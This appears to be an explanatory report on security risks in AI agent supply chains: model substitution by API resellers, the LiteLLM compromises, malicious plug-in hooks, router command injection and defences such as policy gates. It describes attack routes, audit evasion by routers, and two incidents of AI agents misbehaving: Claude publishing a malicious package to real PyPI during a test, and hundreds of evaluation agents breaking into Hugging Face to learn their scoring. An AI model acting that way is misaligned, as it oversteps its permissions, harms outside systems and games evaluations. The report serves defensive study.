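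*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to do something similar from text alone. The method uses temperature, the setting that controls how randomly the model picks its tokens. At a temperature of zero, the model should always pick its top candidate. For some prompts, however, two candidates are almost exactly tied, and tiny fluctuations in the server's arithmetic decide which one the model picks. Even a slight change to the model can break the tie, after which it picks the same token every time.

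The team finds such prompts by sending random short inputs three times each and keeping those that produce more than one answer. This took fewer than 1,500 requests for most of the commercial endpoints the team tested. The customer records how often each answer appears, then repeats the prompts later and compares the frequencies. The method costs about a thirtieth as much as earlier text-only tests.

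This kind of monitoring could also help honest providers. In 2025, bugs in Anthropic's infrastructure degraded Claude's answers for weeks before anyone detected them, even though they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at their peak.

Change detection compares a service's current behaviour with its earlier behaviour, so the customer does not need a copy of the weights. But it misses a reseller that has served the same wrong model since the customer's first request, because the behaviour never changes.

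Most of these methods examine prose or single tokens, but an operator cares more about what an agent does. *AgentProv* (2026) applies the maximum mean discrepancy to tool choices. It runs an endpoint through a fixed set of scenarios many times and records which action the model picks each time. Two samples count as similar only if they come from the same scenario and contain the same choice. With enough samples, the test will detect any difference in how two endpoints choose tools in those scenarios.

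### Honest services also differ

Two companies can serve the same weights and still give measurably different answers, because they choose different temperatures, add their own system prompts or penalise repetition. Zhang, Zhang and Qin compared providers of the same open model on OpenRouter and could tell the two providers apart in 14 of 15 pairs. They attribute the differences to precision and server software. Under the strict definition, at least one provider in each of the 14 pairs was not serving exactly the advertised distribution, but most of these providers were not committing fraud.

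A fairer test must check whether any legitimate configuration of the model could have produced the answers. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, recalibrated the two older text tests, model equality testing and the rank-based test, to allow for this. With 200 requests, neither ever detected a service that swapped 10% of its answers. Mei and colleagues adapted both tests themselves and were promoting a rival method, but a separate check closer to the original design of model equality testing also detected nothing.

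Their own method exploits the fact that a changed setting tends to shift all the answers a little, while a substitute model produces a few very odd ones. It gives each answer a score:

z = Σ(s − H) / √(Σσ²)

For each token, s is its surprise under the genuine model, H is the expected surprise at that point, and σ² is the variance of that surprise. The sums run over all the tokens in the answer. A z of 3 means the answer is three standard deviations more surprising than expected. The tester first finds the temperature at which the scores of the whole batch centre on zero, which absorbs most of the effect of the provider's settings. The tester then counts the answers that still score above 3 and compares that count with the counts from 16 to 19 honest configurations of the genuine model.

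The team simulated cheating services by mixing actual answers from a substitute into answers from the advertised model. The table gives the test's statistical power with 200 requests and answers of up to 30 tokens when the advertised model was Qwen3.8-27B.

| Substitute | 5% swapped | 10% swapped | 25% swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release | 9% | 33% | 73% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a related model | 23% | 73% | 98% |
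| Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller relative | 29% | 83% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from another company | 76% | 100% | 100% |

The test wrongly flagged each honest endpoint at most 6.9% of the time, across 26 endpoints that served Qwen or Gemma models. Nobody could inspect the endpoints directly, so "honest" means only that the provider's documentation and a short probe gave no reason for suspicion. The test detected one substitute at most 7% of the time, even with 400 requests and a quarter of the answers swapped. That substitute was the previous Qwen release, served from its developer's own platform, which gave longer answers at default settings.

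### Swapping only some of the requests

Suppose a service uses a substitute with distribution R for a random share s of its requests. Its answers then follow

Q = (1 − s)P + sR

If a provider swaps only a fraction s of requests, the average features of its answers move only a fraction s of the way from P towards R. The maximum mean discrepancy is a squared distance, so it is s² times that of a full swap. In the earlier example, a full swap gave a discrepancy of 4, so swapping 10% of requests would give 0.04. The chance variation in the tester's estimate shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of samples, so the tester needs about 1/s² times as many samples to detect the partial swap equally well.

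If 250 answers are enough to detect a full swap, then detecting a 10% swap takes roughly 100 times as many, or 25,000, and a 1% swap takes 2.5 million. The most expensive Wikipedia audit that Gao and colleagues ran cost 14 cents. Scaled up by the same factors, a single check of one endpoint would cost $14 for a 10% swap, which a company could easily afford, and $1,400 for a 1% swap.

Looking for individual odd answers can take far fewer queries than comparing averages. If a service swaps the model on 1% of requests at random, the chance that n requests all reach the genuine model is 0.99ⁿ. This falls just below 5% at n = 299, so 299 queries give a 95% chance of at least one substituted answer.

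The customer still has to recognise that answer. If only half of the substitute's answers are distinctive, the number of queries rises to about 598. The genuine model must also almost never produce an answer that looks like the substitute's. To keep the false-alarm rate below 5% over 299 queries, no more than about one in 6,000 genuine answers can look suspicious. If one in 100 did, a customer who treated any suspicious answer as proof would accuse an honest service 95% of the time.

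Zhang, Zhang and Qin show that when a substitute's answers do reveal it like this, the number of queries needed grows roughly as 1/s instead of 1/s². With their random-digit prompts, a typical pair of commercial models took about 8 queries to tell apart at 40% substitution, 16 at 20%, 32 at 10% and 64 at 5%. Those figures measure how well the replies separate honest services from dishonest ones. The complete audit, which fixes its false-alarm threshold in advance, needs more queries. With 80 queries, it detected 30% substitution 85% of the time on average, after the team had excluded 54 of 272 pairs as too similar.

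These calculations assume that the service randomly picks which requests to swap. A reseller could instead swap the model only in the later turns of long conversations, where Tian found most of the savings. An audit made of single questions would then get every answer from the genuine model, however many questions it contained.

### Cheating the test

A dishonest service can also try to recognise audits and send them to the genuine model. A router can read every prompt, and several of the tests above are easy to spot because few ordinary customers send the letter "x" every hour, ask for strings of random digits, or request ten continuations of the same Wikipedia fragment. A service can also store the genuine model's answers to repeated prompts and reuse them. Cai and colleagues warn that providers could do the same with well-known benchmark questions.

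According to Zhang, Zhang and Qin, other researchers have shown that a provider can also fine-tune a weaker model to imitate a stronger model's fingerprint. A service can make a test harder without meaning to. In September 2025, OpenAI began to require at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, which blocked the one-token requests that Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues relied on there. They report no evidence that OpenAI was trying to stop audits.

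The rank-based test is harder for a provider to spot because it can use ordinary conversations and sends each prompt only once. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tried it against a provider that knows how it works. Such a provider might send the genuine model only the prompts on which the substitute's answers would reveal the swap. It would have to predict which prompts those are before answering, using little compute, and nobody seems to have shown how well that would work.

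### When nobody outside has the weights

The rank-based test and the method of Mei and colleagues both require a genuine copy of the model, so they work only for open-weight models. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) describes most customers of closed models as seeing only a fixed interface and having to check answers after the fact, without control over sampling. Its proposed audit uses only the reasoning summaries that some services display.

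A customer who buys Claude or GPT through a reseller can compare the reseller's answers with those of the official service, as the two academic audits of resellers did. This comparison can't reveal a swap by the official provider. The customer could also compare the official service's current answers with saved ones, but this would detect only a change since those answers were saved. No outside test can establish that a closed model was the advertised one on the day the customer first used it.

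### What testing can do

Despite these limits, testing can catch crude swaps cheaply. Each audit by Mei and colleagues cost less than 16 cents in fees and took two to eight minutes on one graphics processor. The audits detected a different company's model most of the time, even when it answered only 5% of requests.

Repeating the audit helps catch subtler swaps. In the hardest row of the table, one audit has a 33% chance of catching a 10% swap. If a customer runs ten audits with fresh prompts and acts when at least two raise an alarm, that chance rises to about 89%. Under the same rule, the customer would wrongly accuse the endpoint with the worst false-alarm rate in that setting, 3.5%, about 5% of the time.

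Tests that look like ordinary traffic also make cheating less profitable. A reseller that can't tell which requests are audits must use the genuine model for nearly every request to avoid suspicion, which removes most of the saving. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues add that a provider would damage its reputation more by being caught rigging its answers to an audit than by being caught making an undisclosed update.

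That argument works best against someone who cheats to save money and needs to do it at scale. An attacker who controls a router may need to alter only one command, such as the package installation in the failing build. The tests described here judge a service by a sample of its answers. *DiFR* (2025) notes that model equality testing and the rank-based test check whether outputs are statistically consistent with a model's distribution. A service could pass every audit without giving the operator proof of which model wrote a particular command. Cai and colleagues concluded that customers who need such proof should look to trusted hardware.

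## How does a compromised component reach an agent?

Attackers can take control of a router that someone else runs. On 21 October 2026, somebody put credential-stealing malware into a new version of LiteLLM, free router software that companies install on their own servers. The project's own release system then delivered the infected version to users.

### The LiteLLM compromise of October 2026

*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026), written on behalf of LiteLLM, describes how the attack began with a mistake five months earlier. On 27 May, the company accidentally published a configuration file containing the master key to an internal platform where it ran coding agents. Staff noticed quickly, removed the file and listed the exposed keys for revocation, but nobody revoked the master key.

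On 10 October, the attacker used that key to enter the platform, where agents submitted code changes to GitHub, the site that hosts LiteLLM's code. The agents used a login token that belonged to the owner of the company's GitHub organisation. The attacker copied the token and gained control of every repository. GitHub normally asks for a second proof of identity before sensitive changes, but not from someone using this kind of token. The attacker then ran automated jobs in LiteLLM's internal repositories to collect more secrets, including two engineers' tokens.

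To stop one person from publishing a release alone, LiteLLM required an authorised engineer to start it and a special account tied to a device in the company's office to approve it. Earlier that week, the company had relaxed this rule to ship fixes faster, so any two engineers could publish a release. The attacker proposed a change that would make the release system fetch its code from a malicious repository. When the proposal was not approved, the attacker used the owner's token to switch off the restrictions and made the change anyway, then started the release with one stolen token and approved it with another. Jensen and Wang point out that the owner's token would also have let the attacker remove the office-device requirement, so the attack would probably have been possible even if the company had not relaxed the rule, but easier to notice.

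LiteLLM (2026) acknowledges that its own pipeline built, signed and published the malicious version, 1.107.0, which therefore carried a genuine signature. The version appeared on PyPI, the main public registry for Python packages, at about 11:40 UTC. LiteLLM learned of it shortly before 13:00, and downloads from PyPI stopped by 13:23. The infected container images stayed available for almost another hour because the company had to wake the people with access to the container registry.

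*LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that several container tags, including "latest" and "main-stable", pointed to infected images during that time. A server set to fetch "main-stable" on every restart could have installed the malware without anyone deciding to upgrade. Operators who had pinned an earlier version were safe, as were enterprise customers using LiteLLM's private release.

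Cornelißen describes the malware using an analysis by the security company SafeDep. A small extra file made it run whenever any Python program started on the machine, even one unrelated to LiteLLM. The malware collected browser passwords, cloud credentials, tokens for AI developer tools and the model providers' keys in LiteLLM's database, and sent them to a web domain that resembled the project's own. It also let the attacker run more code later. Mandava, Govindarajan and colleagues (2026) report in *Inside the LiteLLM 1.107.0 supply chain compromise* that Microsoft's security researchers found the same start-up mechanism.

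*Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports that the cloud security company Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads. Within about four and a half hours of the release, the attacker was testing which AI models stolen Amazon cloud credentials could reach. The download count doesn't show how many victims there were, since build systems and security scanners also download packages automatically, some of them many times. No organisation had publicly confirmed a breach when Martin's article appeared on 26 October.

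### Why a router is worth attacking

Williams (2026), in *AI Autopsy*, calls LiteLLM a natural place for provider keys and other secrets to accumulate. Criminals can use these immediately to run AI services on a stolen account at the owner's expense, which the security industry calls "LLMjacking". Wiz thought the credential tests in October fitted this pattern, and Jensen and Wang found that the attacker had searched LiteLLM's own internal systems mainly for keys to AI models.

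Wiz's *Three's a Crowd* (2026) found LiteLLM in 36% of cloud environments, so an attacker who compromises it once can reach many otherwise unrelated companies.

*Securing the AI Agent* (2026) notes that a compromised gateway library can put malicious code in the path of every request. The reports on the October malware describe stolen credentials and remote access, but not altered prompts or replies. An honest mistake in July, three months earlier, gives some idea of how much a router can change before anyone notices. A LiteLLM update moved some of the instructions in requests that Claude Code sent to Amazon's Bedrock service. This broke caching, which makes repeated text cheaper to process. Customers who reported the problem saw their daily spending rise two- to threefold. LiteLLM fixed the fault after six days. Until then, every request succeeded and the answers were correct, and the only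 symptoms were a falling rate of cache use and higher bills.

### The same project in March

The two LiteLLM releases that Anthropic warned its customers about came from an earlier attack, on 24 March. A criminal group known as TeamPCP had compromised Trivy, an open-source tool that developers use to scan their software for vulnerabilities, and the campaign reached LiteLLM by spreading through developers' tools. Trend Micro, another security company, traced the LiteLLM attack back to Trivy and concluded that the group had not specifically targeted AI infrastructure.

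| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious versions | 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 | 1.107.0 |
| What gave the attacker access | Credentials linked to the Trivy compromise | A leaked key, then the GitHub owner's token |
| Route to PyPI | Direct upload | LiteLLM's own release pipeline |
| Time on PyPI | About 40 minutes | About 1 hour 45 minutes |
| Attackers began testing stolen credentials | Within as little as 24 hours | Within about 4.5 hours |

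The March malware also ran whenever Python started, according to *Reminder* (2026), a notice from the automated build company CircleCI. Dholakia and Jaff (2026) report in *Security Townhall Updates* that PyPI quarantined the two versions after about 40 minutes. LiteLLM's *Security Update* adds that one way of deploying the software was unaffected because it used pinned dependencies.

Forty minutes was still long enough to do a lot of damage. *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reported in August that the attack might have exposed credentials from more than 2,500 organisations and hundreds of thousands of automated build pipelines. Some of the stolen keys still worked nearly five months after the theft, according to TechRadar's *Massive supply-chain attack sees terabytes of data*. Removing a malicious package stops new infections but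 doesn't disable keys that have already been stolen.

After March, LiteLLM rebuilt its release system with isolated environments and stricter checks. These would have made another direct upload harder, but they didn't stop someone who held the organisation owner's token and could switch the checks off.

### What agents add to an old problem

Little in either attack depended on AI. A company failed to revoke a leaked key, gave an internal tool far more access than it needed, and relaxed a safeguard during a busy week. *Securing the AI Agent* argues that the weaknesses in AI infrastructure in general are also mostly ordinary, and that the new element is the amount of young, unmonitored software that has them.

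Agents bring some dangers of their own because they act on text they read and can install new components as they work. Yang and colleagues describe an attacker who plants material where an agent is likely to find it, without touching the model's weights, the system prompt or the servers.

These dangers overlap with ordinary insecurity. People also copy installation commands from web pages without checking them and approve updates they haven't read. The main difference is that agents act faster and with less supervision.

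### Tool descriptions that change after approval

When an operator connects an agent to a remote tool, somebody may read the tool's description and approve it. But the agent reads the description that the tool's server currently sends, which may have changed since then. Suppose a calendar tool's description originally covers listing meetings, and its supplier later adds an instruction to attach the user's notes to every request. The agent may then start sending the notes to the supplier.

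A supplier can also write a tool description that matches common requests so closely that an agent chooses that tool over a legitimate one. Yang and colleagues cite benchmark results in which minor changes to tool descriptions made strong models significantly worse at choosing the right tool.

Those results show that wording affects an agent's choices, but they don't measure attacks on descriptions that an operator has already approved. Nobody seems to have measured how often such attacks happen or succeed. The evidence for this route is weaker than for the others, though an operator can easily detect a change by keeping a copy of the approved text and comparing each new version with it.

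### Plug-ins, skills and the scripts around an agent

Coding agents accept extensions, such as skills and plug-ins, from public marketplaces. A skill is a set of written instructions for a kind of task, often with scripts attached. A plug-in can bundle several additions, including hooks, which are commands that run automatically on events such as a session starting or the agent editing a file. Developers use hooks for chores like formatting code.

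Malicious instructions in a skill work only if the model follows them, and it may recognise them and refuse. A hook avoids this obstacle because the agent program runs it directly, with the privileges the user has given that program. The model doesn't choose the command and may have no record that it ran.

*A Blind Trust, the Bloody Thrust* (Li, Zhang et al., 2026) examines plug-ins that are harmless when installed but acquire malicious hooks in a later update. In one demonstration, after an update to a plug-in the user already trusted, Claude Code loaded three new hooks without notifying the user or asking for approval of the new commands.

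The team then ran attacks of this kind 1,000 times, across 25 combinations of seven agent programs and five models. The attacks had ten different aims, including stealing credentials, copying data and hijacking the computer's processing power. The team confirmed that the attack achieved its full effect in 77% of the runs. The highest rate was 92.5%, on the agent program Hermes. The models explicitly blocked none of the runs, as expected when the command never passes through the model.

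Security software did little better. Microsoft Defender detected none of the malicious files, and three automated checks, one of them designed with hooks in mind, together missed 47.5% of them.

The 77% figure applies to users who have already installed the plug-in and received the malicious update. Li and colleagues did not test how many people an attacker could persuade to install it. They had reported their findings to the makers of the agent programs and were awaiting replies, so some programs may have changed since.

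Attackers have also used hooks in real attacks. In May 2026, a worm (malware that spreads by itself) known as Mini Shai-Hulud infected more than 170 JavaScript packages and two Python packages, including Mistral's official Python library. On developers' machines, it reportedly added a hook to Claude Code's settings that ran the malware at the start of each session. Removing the infected package would not have removed the hook. LiteLLM told its users at the time that it was unaffected because its software contacts Mistral's service directly and never loads Mistral's library.

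### Documentation and unclaimed package names

Many companies now publish a file called llms.txt, which summarises their website or product for AI agents and often includes installation commands. In *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks*, Schneier relays a study of 6,214 web domains belonging to defence contractors, Fortune 500 companies and large technology firms. On 120 sites, these files pointed to at least one software package or web domain that nobody had registered. Anyone could have registered the name and used it to distribute malware.

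TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* lists mostly innocent causes, such as human error, renamed or abandoned packages, copying mistakes and documentation that an AI had made up. For example, a company might rename a package shortly before release and leave the old name in its instructions.

The researchers, from a start-up called Pandex, registered a handful of the names and uploaded harmless packages that contacted their server whenever a machine ran them. According to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers easily trick Fortune-500 companies' AI agents into running arbitrary code*, the first contact came four minutes after the packages went live. Within an hour, a machine at a Fortune 500 company had contacted the server, and a few dozen more followed. Claude, OpenAI's Codex and Hermes had all installed the packages. The team also found that someone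 had already registered one such name and used it to distribute real malware.

In the study, agents inside large companies installed code from strangers because a trusted company's documentation had named it. Reports of the study differ on some details, including whether it covered 8,265 or 8,565 files, but the difference in file counts doesn't affect the main result.

An agent can reach an unclaimed name even when no documentation mentions it, because language models sometimes invent plausible package names. Yang and colleagues cite research showing that these invented names are predictable and recur across models and prompts, so an attacker can register likely ones in advance. The agent then installs the attacker's code instead of getting a harmless "package not found" error. Even a legitimate package can bring in a malicious one, because installing it may also install packages it depends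 on. Common package managers allow those packages to run code during installation, before the agent has used the tool it wanted.

Claude acted as the attacker in an incident that Anthropic documented and the security company Sophos describes. In a test environment, Claude found a document that told developers to install a Python package that did not exist on PyPI. It created a malicious package with that name, registered an account and uploaded the package to the real PyPI, expecting the test environment to download it automatically. The package was available for about an hour and reached 15 legitimate systems outside the test. One of them was a security company's scanner that routinely installs and analyses new packages.

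Corrupted material can also outlast the job in which an agent picked it up, because some agents keep a long-term memory of earlier work and consult it later. Yang and colleagues report an attack in which an outsider planted malicious records in such a memory by sending the agent queries, without direct access to where the records were stored. The attack succeeded 76.8% of the time on average. The agent had in effect written the compromised component itself, and a review of its software packages would not have found it.

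### The break-in at Hugging Face

An attacker can reach many operators at once through a distribution platform. Hugging Face, for example, hosts open models that companies download and run themselves, so altering a popular weights file there could put a backdoor into thousands of systems. In July 2026, Hugging Face discovered that AI agents had broken into part of its production infrastructure.

The agents belonged to OpenAI, which had been running a cybersecurity evaluation. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, found in its *Brief independent investigation* (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an unsanctioned message board, although they were supposed to be isolated from each other. About 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the evaluation was scored.

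Dubach (2026) dates the activity to between 9 and 13 July. The agents reached internal credentials, a database, computing clusters, some source-code repositories and five customer datasets that appeared related to benchmarks. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and reconstructed it largely with its own AI systems. The Record reported that Hugging Face had also tried commercial frontier models, but that their safety filters blocked part of the analysis.

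Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) states that the company found no evidence of tampering with the public models, datasets or Spaces (applications that users host on the site). The Record reported the same finding for the company's software supply chain. Dubach notes that no unauthorised software change shipped, but cautions that this doesn't prove the agents were unable to make one.

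An altered model therefore seems unlikely. Hugging Face had a record of about 17,600 agent actions to examine, and tampering with public weights would not have helped the agents learn how OpenAI scored them. Still, this conclusion rests mostly on Hugging Face's investigation of its own systems.

Operators who recorded the hash of a model's weights before 9 July can compare it with the hash of a fresh download to see whether the weights have changed. An operator who first downloaded the model after the break-in has no earlier hash, and would need one from the model's developer that had not passed through Hugging Face.

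## Why do controls inside the application not close the gap?

An operator who can't tell whether a component has changed can still control what the agent does with it. Application-layer controls stop many ordinary mistakes, and some limit the damage a compromised component can do. But they check the agent's actions on the assumption that it is still the agent the operator tested.

### The argument from composition

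Oswal and Cadeddu divide the governance of agents into five questions: whether the operator knows the agent exists, whether the agent can prove which agent it is, whether it may take a given action, whether an outsider can check what happened, and what the agent is made of. Their company's system addresses the first four when an agent makes a request, but not yet the fifth.

Their example of an agent that emails a business partner shows how a replaced package gets past the first four. When the agent starts, the platform gives it a short-lived credential based on facts the agent can't choose, such as where it runs and which service account it uses. Replacing the package changes none of these facts, so the agent receives the same credential. The policy engine, which checks each action against the rules, allows the email because the recipient is permitted. The system then adds a genuine entry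 to its signed ledger, which the customer can verify without the vendor's help. The new package may have changed the email's text, but no step compares the package with the one the operator tested.

However, if the new package makes the agent request something forbidden, the policy engine refuses and the steps no longer run identically. These controls can therefore catch a compromise if its effects break a rule. An operator could also tie the credential to the hash of the agent's container image, so that an altered image would get no credential. That would close part of the gap, but it is a check on the substrate, and it wouldn't cover packages that the agent installs later or a model that a provider runs elsewhere.

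Oswal and Cadeddu point out that timing adds to the problem. Operators usually vet components when they deploy an agent and rely on the result for every later request, but any name that isn't pinned can later refer to a different component.

The same gap makes investigations harder. After a harmful action, the operator needs to know whether the model made a bad decision, somebody edited a tool description, or a package contained malware. A log of permitted actions can look the same in all three cases.

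### Checks that fail together with the agent

A check also has to keep working after the compromise it is meant to catch, which is difficult when it runs in the same process as the agent. In *AgentKernel*, Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026) give the example of Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, which adds policies and approvals to agents. They quote Microsoft's description of it as "application-level governance, not OS kernel-level isolation". Its policy engine shares a process with the agents it governs, so malicious code that takes over the process could alter or bypass the engine. Zou and colleagues are promoting their own operating-system layer as the solution, but Microsoft's description supports them on this point.

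Running the check as a separate program may not be enough. October's infected LiteLLM release launched its malware whenever any Python program started, so a security monitor written in Python and installed alongside it would probably have launched the malware too.

Some checks depend on information that the supplier of a component provides. Iyer and Babu (2026), in *The Gate Is Only as Honest as Its Contracts*, examine a gate that hides dangerous tools from an agent, so that even an agent under an attacker's influence can't call them. The gate identifies dangerous tools from their "contracts", which declare what each tool does and how risky it is. Iyer and Babu argue that the gate therefore shifts the operator's trust to the contracts rather than removing the need for it. If a contract describes a dangerous tool as harmless, the gate won't hide the tool.

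Controls can also stop working without an attack. Oswal and Cadeddu report that a verifier in their own system checked nothing for fifty days while showing its status as ready. The system treated the absence of errors as a sign of health, so a disconnected verifier looked the same as a working one.

They still consider checks inside the agent's process sufficient when the agent has a small, fixed set of actions and deals with no outside parties, and when nobody will ever need independent proof of what it did. They recommend the simpler design in that case.

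### Routers that rewrite commands

Routers are a practical test of these controls because they can change a command after the model writes it but before it reaches the operator's checks. For *Your Agent Is Mine*, Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026) bought access to 28 routers from online shops and collected 400 free ones from public communities.

*Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (Crosley, 2026) describes how the team tested the routers. The team opened an account with each router and ran a coding agent through it in a sandbox, an isolated environment where malicious code could do no harm. It executed every command that came back and watched for unexpected network connections and file changes. It counted a router as injecting malicious code only if the router had replaced a command or package name with one that an attacker controlled.

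One paid router and eight free ones did this. The team also sent planted Amazon cloud credentials through the routers, and somebody used them after they had passed through 17 of the free ones. One free router emptied a planted cryptocurrency wallet that held less than $50.

Two of the nine routers hid their behaviour. One left the first 50 requests alone. The other altered commands only in sessions where the agent ran them without human approval, and only for projects written in Rust or Go. An operator testing the second router on a Python project would have found nothing wrong. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that other routers may have had triggers their tests did not set off, so nine is a minimum for this sample.

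The sample covers the cheap end of the market. Most of the routers came from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities, and most of the free ones were built from two open-source templates. The study left out enterprise services, so its rate of about 2% is weak evidence about large commercial routers or those that companies run for themselves.

A later study, *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), tested 20 routers that sold GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5 and found no confirmed code injection in 3,332 responses to requests about code and software set-up. This is compatible with the earlier result. Its requests were standalone, so they might not have triggered a router that waits for a long agent session or for valuable credentials. The sample was also small. If each router had the same chance of injecting code as those in the earlier study (9 in 428), there would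 still be a 65% chance that none of the 20 did.

Wu and colleagues found that four routers returned tool calls even though the request had explicitly disabled tools. When they repeated the tests 11 to 18 days later, none did. They don't accuse the routers of malice. Software that enforces its own tool permissions would have rejected these calls, so an application-layer control can solve this particular router problem.

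An operator can also choose an honest router and still depend on a dishonest one, because some routers buy their access from other routers. Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer* notes that customers typically configure only the first router and can't see the rest of the path. To study this, Liu and colleagues set up poorly secured routers as decoys, and other people's services began sending traffic through them. The traffic included 440 sessions of OpenAI's Codex, which exposed 99 credentials. In 401 of these sessions, the agent ran commands without asking for approval, so a malicious router could have made it run the router's own commands immediately.

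### Three defences on the operator's side

Liu and colleagues tested three defences that operators can install without a provider's help. The table gives the results Crosley reports, all from artificial data that the team generated.

| Defence | Replaced commands | Replaced package names | Delayed or targeted attacks | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy gate | 100% blocked | 100% blocked | Not measured | 1.0% |
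| Anomaly screening | 89.0% flagged | 50.0% flagged | 50.9% flagged | 6.7% |
| Append-only log | Recorded only | Recorded only | Recorded only | None, as it raises no alarms |

The policy gate lets commands download only from listed web domains and install only listed packages. The team tested it on 1,000 harmless commands and 1,000 malicious ones. All of its false alarms came from legitimate download sites missing from the list. But when the team simulated an attacker who knew about the gate and placed malicious code somewhere the gate already allowed, every attack got through. The gate checks where code comes from and what it is called, not what it does.

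The gate's effectiveness also depends on what its list covers. Crosley points out that Liu and colleagues describe the gate as checking only domains in one part of their paper, but that the version with the perfect score also checks package names. A gate that checks only domains would probably miss a lookalike package, because the agent would download it from the same registry as the genuine one.

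Anomaly screening looks for commands that seem unusual, such as those with risky patterns or random-looking text. It has no copy of what the model wrote, so it can only check whether a command is plausible. A command to install a lookalike package is as plausible as one to install the real package, which probably explains why screening caught only half of these attacks. When false alarms were reduced to 1%, screening caught 43.5% of the replaced commands and almost none of the replaced package names.

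Even the original false-alarm rate of 6.7% would be hard to manage. If an agent issues 1,000 commands a day and a router alters one of them, the operator would receive about 67 false alarms and at most one real one. Someone would have to investigate every alarm quickly, because the agent would either be waiting for a decision or already running the command.

The append-only log records each request and response, along with details of the router, and nobody can edit an entry later without detection. Each entry takes up only about 1.26 kilobytes, so it's practical to keep them all. The log doesn't prevent attacks, but if a router turns out to be malicious, an operator can use the log to find which sessions went through that router and which credentials they exposed. Because the log records responses as they arrived, it can't show whether a command came from the model.

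None of the three controls protects secrets in the agent's requests. Xie and colleagues note that checking incoming replies cannot protect a password that the router has already read in an outgoing request.

### When the altered command arrives

Liu and colleagues also built a malicious router and connected it to four agent programs. The altered commands reached the programs in a valid form at least 99.6% of the time, but the team did not measure how often the agents ran them.

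Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* They wrote 400 harmful actions, 100 each for running malicious code, stealing private data, compromising the software supply chain and adding faulty code. Their router inserted one action into each run of a coding agent working on one of three real repair tasks, for a total of 1,200 runs per set-up. The crudest method replaced the model's whole reply. A subtler one also rewrote the explanation so that the harmful action looked like a sensible next step.

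Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode blocked none of the actions, even under more restrictive settings. Claude Code's planning mode instructs the model to only read files and propose changes, but this doesn't stop actions that come from the router instead of the model. Other settings ask a model to review each action, but the agent programs sent those review requests through the same router, which could tamper with them too. Fu and colleagues didn't test Claude Code's default mode, in which a person approves actions one by one, so the experiment doesn't show how well human approval works.

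The attacks also left few signs in the agents' results. In tests of Claude Code with four different models, inserting a harmful action lowered the share of tasks completed by 0.9 to 7.3 percentage points. An operator who judged the agent by whether it fixed the bug would often have missed the attack.

The team then added two defences to Claude Code. A list of permitted domains and packages stopped 31–44% of the harmful actions, depending on how the router had inserted them. Review by a second model, this time connected directly to its provider, stopped 39–64%. The reviewers also blocked harmless actions, which made up 9–53% of everything they stopped.

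Liu and colleagues' policy gate had scored 100% with similar rules because their test attacks all used an unlisted domain or package. Many actions in the later experiment didn't download anything. An edit that introduces a bug into a file, for example, contains no web address or package name to check against a list. The review system couldn't catch such edits either, because it never examined them. Fu and colleagues wrote the harmful actions by hand, so the percentages don't predict how often the defences would stop real attackers.

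### Limiting what a compromised agent can do

A good reply is that an operator doesn't need to know why an agent has gone wrong if the agent lacks the power to do much harm. Security engineers call this the principle of least privilege, under which each program gets only the authority its task requires.

Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, builds a whole design around this principle. One component, the reasoning plane, decides whether an agent may take an action. The company's existing network, identity, device and data systems, the other four planes, then enforce the decision. Agents often act for somebody who is acting for somebody else, so the design calculates an agent's authority from the whole chain:

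K* = K₁ ∩ K₂ ∩ … ∩ Kₙ

Each K is the set of actions that one party in the chain may take, and their intersection (∩) contains only the actions that appear in every set. Adding another party can reduce the agent's authority but never increase it.

Suppose a bank customer, Alice, asks an employee to pay her electricity bill, and the employee passes the task to an agent. Alice can authorise payments only from her own account. The employee can work on any customer's account but can't send more than $5,000. The bank gives the agent permission to pay electricity companies. Together, these limits allow the agent to pay an electricity company up to $5,000 from Alice's account.

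Suppose a corrupted package makes the agent try to move money out of another customer's account. That customer isn't part of the chain, so the reasoning plane blocks the transfer. It would also block a transfer of Alice's money to a stranger. Tallam's design requires a person to approve even a payment within the limits, because the bank can't easily reverse it. The result is the same whether the cause was a swapped model, malware or a mistake.

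The design also restricts combinations of actions. A coding agent may need to read a password for one job and publish code for another, but doing both in one session could leak the password. Under Tallam's rules, an agent that reads the password loses permission to publish for the rest of the session.

Tallam tested the decision-making software on 5,000 randomly generated chains. It calculated the agent's authority correctly every time and rejected all 5,000 attempts to pass on more authority than the giver had. Decisions took 5 to 15 microseconds on average. The tests simulated the agent and the enforcement systems, so they show that the logic works but not how a real bank's systems would withstand an attack.

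October's attack on LiteLLM suggests how much limiting what an agent's token can do could help. The company's internal agents held the organisation owner's token, which the attacker used to switch off the release restrictions. The attacker could not have done this with a token that could only propose changes to a few repositories.

Limits of this kind need not make agents much less useful. Tallam cites CaMeL, an earlier defence that restricts where an agent can send data. Agents completed 77% of tasks in a standard benchmark with CaMeL, compared with 84% without it.

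### Harm within the agent's authority

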